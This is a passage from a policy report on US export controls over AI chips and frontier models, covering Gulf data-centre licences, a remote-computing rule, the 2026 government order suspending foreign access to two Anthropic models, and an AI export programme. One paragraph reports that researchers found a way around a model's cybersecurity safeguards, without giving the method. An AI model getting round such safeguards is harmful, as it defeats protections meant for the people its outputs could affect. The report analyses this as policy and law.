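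Breaking a licence can bring heavy penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports. Humain would probably fear this more than a fine, because it could not buy the next generation of chips. But BIS first has to discover the violation, and Burga describes the bureau as "chronically underfunded and understaffed".

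### What Washington approved, and when it stopped asking

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The approvals require both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", supervised by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). By a rough calculation, 35,000 such chips would not fill even the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, so both companies would need further permission for their larger plans.

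Microsoft disclosed its own licences the same month. Under the Biden administration it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and in September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of another 60,400. This is far less computing power than G42's allowance, despite the larger number, because the A100 dates from 2020 and one GB300 does the work of many A100s. Microsoft said the new licences were based on updated and stringent safeguards.

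The quantities are public because the government and Microsoft chose to announce them. The 2018 law lets the government keep licence applications and related information confidential, so the public can't check what G42 has to report, how often anyone inspects it, or whether any condition restricts the Emirati security services. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published security plan would help a thief. But the government also hasn't published a list of forbidden uses, which would not help a thief much.

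Licences then became much less important in the UAE. In July 2026 the United States moved the country into group A:5 of its export rules, which consists mostly of close allies. Hancock reports that G42 can therefore buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, unless it changes its structure. Saudi Arabia is not in group A:5.

Both countries are in group D:4, which the United States created because of concerns about missile technology. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a list of restricted destinations that excluded any D-group country also in A:5 or A:6. Adding a country to A:5 can therefore lift the restriction even if the country stays in group D.

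Conditions in G42's older licences should still apply to the chips it bought under them. New chips that need no licence have no such conditions, so any promises G42 made about them would have to be in a contract or an agreement between the US and UAE governments, where outsiders are even less likely to see them.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The best-known contract of this sort is the assurance agreement that came with Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024. American officials had worried for years about G42's links to China. Microsoft described the agreement as binding and said it assured the American and Emirati governments that the companies would develop and deploy AI in a secure, trusted and responsible way. The companies have published summaries but not the full text.

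Press reports at the time described some of the terms. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, check who its customers were, and bar Chinese firms from using Microsoft's services to train models. These "know your customer" checks resemble those a bank makes before opening an account. They should expose a Chinese developer hiding behind a shell company in Dubai, but they would not stop the Emirati interior ministry from using the services under its own name.

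Protecting the weights was harder because, in May 2024, encryption could not fully secure them while a model was running. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that month that the company was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre that would house the chips and weights and admit very few people.

The enforcement clause is the agreement's most unusual feature. Smith said that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London and, if it won, pursue G42's assets in many countries. Microsoft would therefore not need to persuade an Emirati judge to rule against a company whose chairman is the president's brother. But it would need evidence of a breach, and it would have to be willing to bring a case against a company it partly owns.

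G42 has since built its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it presents as a framework for keeping advanced chips secure and in line with American export rules. G42 deserves some credit if it does this well, and it has a strong reason to, since it could otherwise lose its chip supply. But the system is meant to satisfy the exporter, and it gives no obvious role to an Emirati who suspects that a ministry is misusing the machines.

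### Whom the duties protect

The table counts the duties in the published terms and the main press accounts. It leaves out purely commercial promises, such as the UAE's pledge to invest in Stargate's American data centres.

| Source of the duties | Duties that protect the technology | Duties that protect residents |
|---|---|---|
| Campus announcement, May 2025 | 4: prevent diversion, control access, check customers, reserve the computing power for US and approved clouds | 0 |
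| The UAE's side of the bargain, as Reuters reported it | 1: cut AI ties with China | 0 |
| Chip approvals, November 2025 | 2: security, reporting | 0 |
| Microsoft and G42 agreement, 2024 | 3: remove Chinese equipment, check customers, keep the technology secure | 1: develop and deploy AI responsibly |

The total is ten to one, but the exact ratio means little because some of the ten overlap and the unpublished texts may contain more duties of either sort. Still, governments and companies usually advertise their most popular promises. If a licence barred G42 from helping to track dissidents, the Commerce Department could easily have answered critics of the deal by saying so, but it has not.

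The only duty in the last column is also the vaguest. "Responsibly" could mean that G42 must refuse to build a system for finding the ruler's critics, or that it must test its chatbots for mistakes. An arbitrator in London would therefore have trouble fining anyone for breaching this duty.

Since 2020, the export regulations have required BIS to consider, before granting a licence, whether the buyer might use controlled goods to violate human rights. An official could refuse an application on those grounds or approve it with a secret condition. But misuse may begin years after this review, for example under a new interior minister. There is also no review when a buyer no longer needs a licence, which is currently the case for G42.

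Washington's priorities follow from the purpose of export controls, which is to protect American security. A Chinese military laboratory with 35,000 top chips would threaten that security more than Emirati police would. Some measures could also incidentally protect residents. For example, someone checking detailed usage logs for smugglers might discover a surveillance project, but would then have to decide whether it fell within their remit.

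### The Diffusion rule and its long removal

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with a worldwide system. Its AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. A few close allies could buy chips with almost no limits, arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia could buy none, and everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could buy them up to a cap.

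According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, a company in the middle group of countries could receive about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. Trusted American cloud companies could separately put up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries. A single gigawatt can power more than half a million H100s, so Stargate UAE could hardly have fitted under the national cap.

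The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Suppliers would have needed to meet strict security standards before storing those weights in much of the world.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, the day of the ceremony in Abu Dhabi. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally removed it only a year and a half later, and until then exporters were unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that its leniency did not extend to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed state, or owned by a parent there, so sellers still needed licences to supply them. Genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop their existing activities.

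### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one from a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur. It sends its training data over the internet and gets back a finished model, and no chip crosses a border after the first delivery. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in this way to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). BIS adds, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

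*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains when exporters need a licence. They need one if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies worldwide, so it covers the UAE despite its new status. It also applies to someone who already has the chips and later changes how they use them.

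The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. They would draw around a megawatt, about a thousandth of the planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

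The threshold applies to the total for a data centre, or for several that work as one. If four Chinese customers each rented 200 H100s from G42, G42 would be over the limit even though each customer alone would be well under it. G42 would have to know each customer's ultimate owner. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

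The rule also restores licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so Humain probably needs licences. The UAE should stay exempt if the old exception for A:5 countries still applies. The rule extends the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Users in those five countries that are headquartered in the US don't need a licence, but the seller must report the transaction. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going on to China.

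The rule does not restrict how the host government uses the chips. A Saudi ministry could use 100,000 of them to read its citizens' messages without coming near the threshold, since no Chinese company is involved. The rule also formally abolishes the Diffusion rule's restriction on model weights, a control that might have mattered to suppliers. By then, Washington had found another way to control access to models abroad, which it used against Anthropic in June.

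BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the text. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. A human-rights group could submit a comment asking for a condition on surveillance, although the rule's stated purpose offers little support for one.

### Do the data centres give Washington influence?

Supporters of the Gulf deals can point to a real concession from the UAE, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China. In the week before the campus announcement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had urged Washington to make the Gulf states give up investments in Chinese AI and semiconductors in exchange for chips. Refusing to sell would not have secured the UAE's promise and might have sent the Emirates to Chinese suppliers, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider a real source of future competition.

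US influence can continue after construction because a data centre needs constant supplies. Chips age quickly and break, and the software and best models come from American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026) argue that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. A Gulf government that builds its public services on American models would be harmed more by this than one that never adopted them.

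G42's recent behaviour suggests that its need for American chips puts the state-backed company under considerable influence. Hancock reports that G42 executives have held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, and that experts link this to chip supplies after 2027. In the same article, Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates suggests that both G42 and Humain want outside capital partly to keep their access to American technology.

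The opposing argument is that the US can block future chip deliveries but can't easily recover chips it has already delivered, which keep working without a new licence. If relations broke down, the host country could seize the data centre, a danger that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy include among the arguments for tighter control. The host would lose spare parts, updates and probably the American models, but it could still run an open-weight model on tens of thousands of powerful chips for years. That would be more than enough computing power to read a small population's messages.

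The dependence is also mutual. American companies are renting Gulf capacity, and the Commerce Department advertised the Abu Dhabi campus as a base for serving nearly half of the world's population. If an American cloud company ran part of its global service from there, a US threat to cut off the site would hurt that company too. After the Iranian attacks, the United States may also have to help defend data centres that its own companies depend on. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn more generally that overly generous Gulf deals would move a strategic industry to states that don't share American interests, and that the United States would lose its leverage over them.

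Each argument is right about a different period. American influence is strongest before a shipment and weakens once the chips are in place, though it recovers somewhat as they become outdated. Washington therefore gets more from many small approvals than from one large one. The 2025 approvals followed this logic, since G42 needed more than the 35,000 chips it was allowed and would have to apply again. The July 2026 change gave up much of that advantage, at least until 2027.

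Influence over a Gulf state's China policy doesn't automatically give Washington influence over how its ruler treats residents. Washington would have to ask for that, and the best time is before it approves the next phase. A modest request might be a ban on using the chips to identify peaceful critics, with usage logs open to an independent inspector. The UAE might refuse, or accept and cheat, but it accepted intrusive checks on its Chinese customers when access to the chips depended on them.

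## How the US government can cut off a model abroad

A chip licence lets the US government decide which machines a foreign data centre may install. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two Anthropic models already in use, and within hours nobody outside the company could use either. The department withdrew its order 18 days later without settling whether it had the power to issue it.

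### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of its hacking abilities. The developer could then give agencies access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got the model, and choose those partners together with officials. By its terms, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

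Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations.

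The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Officials considered the bypass dangerous, while Anthropic considered it minor. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Bracy recounts in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that another official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging.

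Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

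Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. That includes every foreign ministry, a Canadian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models, the two strongest versions of Claude, for everybody, including Americans. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so government offices that used Claude kept the rest of the service.

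The Commerce Department restored access in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government approved more than 100 institutions, all of them American. Under those terms, the French government's cyber-defenders had no access to Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at an approved American bank could use it.

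The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had tightened the safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists commitments to the US government, including earlier access to new models, quick reports of misuse and computing power for joint research. After the licence requirement ended, the company was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5.

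### A letter to one company

BIS, the export-control office, normally changes its rules by publishing new ones that apply to everyone. It can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. The June letter went much further, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

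The letter, which took a product away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, also required less consultation than a shipment of chips. Other departments review chip licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

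Neither provision easily supports the order. A Chinese intelligence service might well want a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and Mayer Brown accepts that the government's concern had some factual basis. That is a reason to keep the model from the Chinese government, but it doesn't explain why a hospital in Toronto needed a licence. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

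Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the other provision in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

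The last question reflected a suspicion that the administration had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February after their dispute over military uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The public record doesn't establish whether the dispute influenced the decision. Either way, the possibility is worrying for foreign customers, because a ministry in Madrid can do nothing about its supplier's relations with the Pentagon.

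The law professor Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that export law, though it is about foreigners, was the quickest way to get a model off the market altogether. The US government can't recall AI software the way it can act against an unsafe drug. The Defense Production Act is mainly for ordering companies to produce things. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency with a substantially foreign source, and they exempt "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Export law was ready to use, but it offers no obvious way to stop an American from using an American model at home. Foreign governments are therefore the easiest customers for Washington to cut off, even when its complaint is about the supplier.

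### Whether an answer is an export

Suppose an official in Tallinn asks Fable 5 to summarise a draft law. The request goes to a server in the United States, where the model runs and sends back a page of text. If nothing in that exchange is an export, the department had no power to require a licence for it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A company that sent a file of weights to Tallinn would clearly be exporting something, but the official in this example never receives the weights. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users. It would affect foreign employees who work directly on the model, including some of the people Anthropic might need to fix a safeguard.

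The text of a model's answer crosses the border. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that would help somebody carry out a cyberattack. A summary of an Estonian bill would not qualify. To ban all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers, so only a complete ban would work.

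Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without mentioning individual answers or naming the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

The government's other argument concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, letting foreigners question the model gradually transfers the technology to them. Anthropic could find this argument awkward to dispute in court because it has often accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way.

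The Harvard essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, though this is slow and difficult. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the chance of distillation shouldn't turn a chatbot's answer into an export. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

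BIS's own record is the best evidence against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

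The objectors have the better case for a routine request like the one from Tallinn. Rozenshtein's calling the authority "plausible" seems fair for a narrower order about answers that help with cyberattacks, particularly if the government could show that the filters had failed. No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, filed a suit on 23 June asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably removed most of the reason for a ruling.

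The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on remote computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), did not resolve the question either, because its licence requirement applies to chips, not models. The department could therefore send a similar letter before any court decided whether the first one was lawful.

### Washington's list of approved customers

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners. The US government had approved each of them individually, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The company warned that such restricted access should not become the default.

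OpenAI described the government's intervention as a request. It had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-July that officials were dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

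The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary scheme in the June order would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Kessler addressed this problem at his July hearing, saying companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

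The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing and contradicts the June order. The contradiction is less clear than the think tank suggests, because the order's ban on compulsory licences limits only what its own section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. But the think tank is right about the practical effect, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best product for more than two weeks will probably treat a request as an instruction.

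The administration completed the framework by its 1 August deadline and kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published it.

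The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This is still unclear from the main public accounts from November and early December. Congress had not settled the question either. The Frontier Act, one of the bills that the Center for American Progress cites as an early attempt at public rules, was still not law in early December.

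The June order gives the US government access ahead of all "other trusted partners" and lets officials help choose those partners, but it neither includes nor excludes foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. For a future model, the institute might get early access as a trusted partner, wait until American agencies have had their 30 days, or get no access before the public does.

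If a government has bought a national version, its supplier might also be unable to move the service to a new model until Washington has approved either the model or the government. A 12-day delay would hardly matter to a chatbot for schoolchildren, but it could matter to a national cyber-defence centre if attackers already had a comparable tool and American defenders had been using the new model since its release.

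Being an ally may not guarantee approval. Semafor reported that American officials were worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. They were reportedly referring to a telecommunications company in South Korea, which has a defence treaty with the United States. The worry might have been justified, but a company left off an approved customer list has little basis to contest the decision if the criteria are secret.

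### What allied governments could do

European politicians across the political spectrum reacted similarly. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

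Christakis thinks Washington was wrongly accused of aiming a "kill switch" at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and Americans lost access along with Europeans. This account of the motive is convincing, but a power-grid operator in Lyon loses the same tool whatever the motive was.

Christakis also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the danger they pose. On paper, it barred a French expert who protects hospitals but not an American criminal. Bracy describes a similar complaint in an open letter to the administration, in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

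Contracts gave customers little protection against the order. Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but it still lost access. A contract with an American supplier doesn't bind the US government, and supply contracts commonly excuse a company that stops service because the law requires it. A foreign ministry might be able to negotiate a refund or help with moving its data to another service, but it could not have made Anthropic break American law. Microsoft's promise to fight suspension orders in court is more useful, though a lawsuit takes much longer than 90 minutes.

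Public accounts describe no government that used a contract to regain access. Diplomacy had no visible effect either. G7 leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies in France the following week. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusions. Negotiations between Anthropic and the US government restored access.

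HSF Kramer advises companies that depend on these models to review their supplier contracts and make contingency plans. For a ministry, the obvious plan is to keep a second model ready. A second model from an American company would protect against a dispute between the US government and one supplier, like the one in June, but not against an order that covered several suppliers. For that, the ministry would need a model from another country or one with open weights, which would probably perform worse.

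Some governments and companies are looking for such alternatives. The European Commission had proposed a package of measures on chips, cloud computing and AI earlier in June. British firms including BAE Systems announced plans for what they called the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI expects other countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which would seem to work against a policy meant to protect American security.

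Christakis warns that Europe would harm itself by giving up the American models now, because its banks and hospitals need the best available help to repair their software. Foreign governments have also kept buying. Abu Dhabi and Chile signed agreements with OpenAI in November, five months after the shutdown. They may have judged that a few weeks without the newest model was an acceptable risk, or that no other supplier offered anything as good.

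### Where an order would have less effect

The effect of a US order depends on where the model runs. The table covers the case where the US government orders the supplier to stop serving one foreign country.

| Where the model runs | How well export law fits | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's servers in the United States | Doubtful, because the user never receives the weights | The supplier ends access within hours |
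| A data centre in the host country that the supplier controls | Better, because the weights are abroad | The supplier ends access remotely, unless the host has taken over the machines |
| Disconnected machines that the host controls | Better, for the same reason | The supplier stops sending updates, but the existing copy may keep running |
| Any computer with a downloaded open-weight model | Poor, because the developer has already published the weights | Very little |

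The US government's legal case is therefore weakest where it has the most practical control. It could cut off the official in Tallinn from Fable 5 in an evening, although a court might later rule that it had no right to. If a supplier had placed the weights on a disconnected machine in Abu Dhabi, the department would have a much stronger claim that an export had taken place, but nobody in America could shut the model off.

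The government could still forbid repairs and updates or threaten the local operator's chip supply, but these measures might take months to have an effect. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that no one can contain the distribution of an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

The ability to cut off a model quickly is also of limited use unless the government has a reason to act. In June the government cited American security and accused no foreign customer of misusing the models. The provision about military intelligence applies to a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It was not written to stop the police of an American partner in the Gulf from tracking the ruler's critics. To cut off such a force, BIS would need a different legal ground, evidence of what the police were doing,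 and a decision that stopping them was worth a dispute with a partner.

If the government wanted to stop one abusive ministry, a letter naming that ministry would be closer to how BIS has used this power than a ban on all foreigners, and would do less damage to everyone else. Nothing in the June episode suggests that the supplier would have had technical difficulty closing one ministry's account, as long as the ministry used the supplier's own servers and did not conceal its use behind another customer's account.

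The next order might also be better able to block foreigners without blocking Americans. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality information. The June shutdown hurt American users too, and Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick solution because a long ban could damage confidence in the country's AI industry. If suppliers can check nationality, a future ban could leave American customers online, and the government would have less reason to resolve it quickly.

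## Which governments are chosen, and by whom

Washington can withhold chips from a foreign government and, as the June order showed, models. The supplier can also turn a customer down. A country that wants a full sovereign AI deal therefore needs approval from both, and their criteria differ somewhat.

### The American SI Exports Program

The US government's main scheme for promoting AI sales abroad is the American SI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs. President Trump created it in July 2025 as the American AI Exports Program. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but the program also covers data-labelling software, so its name is not a reliable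 guide to what a foreign buyer would get.

*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) is the founding order, Executive Order 14320. Its purpose is to get other countries to adopt American AI, standards and "governance models", and to make them less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It directs the department to invite consortia of companies to offer foreign buyers a "full stack" with five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, data tools, AI models, security, and applications.

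The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for proposals, which were accepted from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The order's examples of AI applications included education, healthcare and agriculture. The call added defence, finance, law and government administration, so a package may contain software for a foreign army.

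Each consortium needs an American company as its lead, or anchor member. Companies from a "country of concern" cannot take part. The law firm Pillsbury lists these countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of any company whose model is in the package.

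The ownership rule for models has two exceptions. An open-weight model from a friendly country qualifies if an American company installs and supports it. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country. For example, a closed model from a South Korean company could go into a package for South Korea but not one for Vietnam.

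Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department approved a first group of 33 consortia. Some companies lead several, so there are only 19 anchors, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). OpenAI is also an anchor. Salesforce is offering its own cloud and AI agents, which can run on its own or other companies' models.

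Approval puts a package on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments. It also brings faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The founding order mentions loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The government guarantees none of this to an approved consortium, and approval is not a contract with any buyer.

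### How a country gets onto the menu

Companies, rather than foreign governments, apply to the programme and name the countries or regions where they want to sell, so the initial choice of countries is mostly theirs. The department can then approve a package for any foreign market if it decides that this serves the US national interest.

If a health ministry in Indonesia wanted AI for its rural clinics, an American official in Jakarta could show it packages from several consortia, and it could buy one layer without the rest. The seller would need a licence under the November chip rule if an Indonesian company were to own the chips, and the programme could move that application up the queue. A federal agency might guarantee the loan. If no consortium offered what the ministry wanted, companies could form a new group for that deal through a second route, called "on-demand", which opened for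 applications on 30 November.

The department judges a standing package on whether it complies with the programme's rules, how far it advances the order's goals, its national security risks, and its cybersecurity. The department uses no fixed scoring and sets no limit on the number of winners.

None of the four deals with human rights or what a government might do to its own people. The closest is the security review, which covers who will use the technology and for what. An official could use that review to object to a sale to a secret police force. But standing consortia often have no buyer yet, and the call accepts preliminary information from companies that don't know their end users. Applicants must also describe their privacy measures, but these are for securing the software and AI systems. They would help keep hackers out of a ministry's files, but wouldn't limit how the ministry uses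 those files.

The call for proposals contains no test of whether a buyer deserves trust, although officials describe the customers as trusted. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, spoke in an International Trade Administration press release of "trusted partners" and of building on American "technology, standards, and values". The programme's website, the Commerce Department's *AI Consortia*, also refers to trusted buyers.

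The omission matters less for chips, because export officials already have to consider human rights when they review a licence. A chatbot or cloud service may not need a licence, in which case nobody has to do that review. The programme would be a natural place to do it, since the government is choosing to support these sales with its diplomats and possibly its money.

A country can also lose Washington's favour. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls. Consequences could include import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. The rule contains no such warning for countries that use their chips to identify critics of the government.

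### Qatar's direct deal

A rich enough government can negotiate directly with Washington instead of choosing from preset offers. On 23 November, a week after the list of consortia came out, the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement with Qatar that will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

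The security requirements resemble those for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and the department's export-control bureau will monitor compliance. The announcement mentions an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, as well as the American trade surplus with Qatar and the two countries' security ties. It includes no condition about Qatari residents. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes Qatar as Not Free.

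American companies will run the sites that get two-thirds of the chips, so they will probably have more opportunity to notice misuse there than at QAI. Whether they would act depends on the contracts and their willingness to upset the host government.

### The countries OpenAI works with

Suppliers also choose which governments to work with, and OpenAI's choices are the easiest to follow. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford counted 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives under way in June 2026. Chile has since signed, which would bring the total to 19 if none of the others has lapsed.

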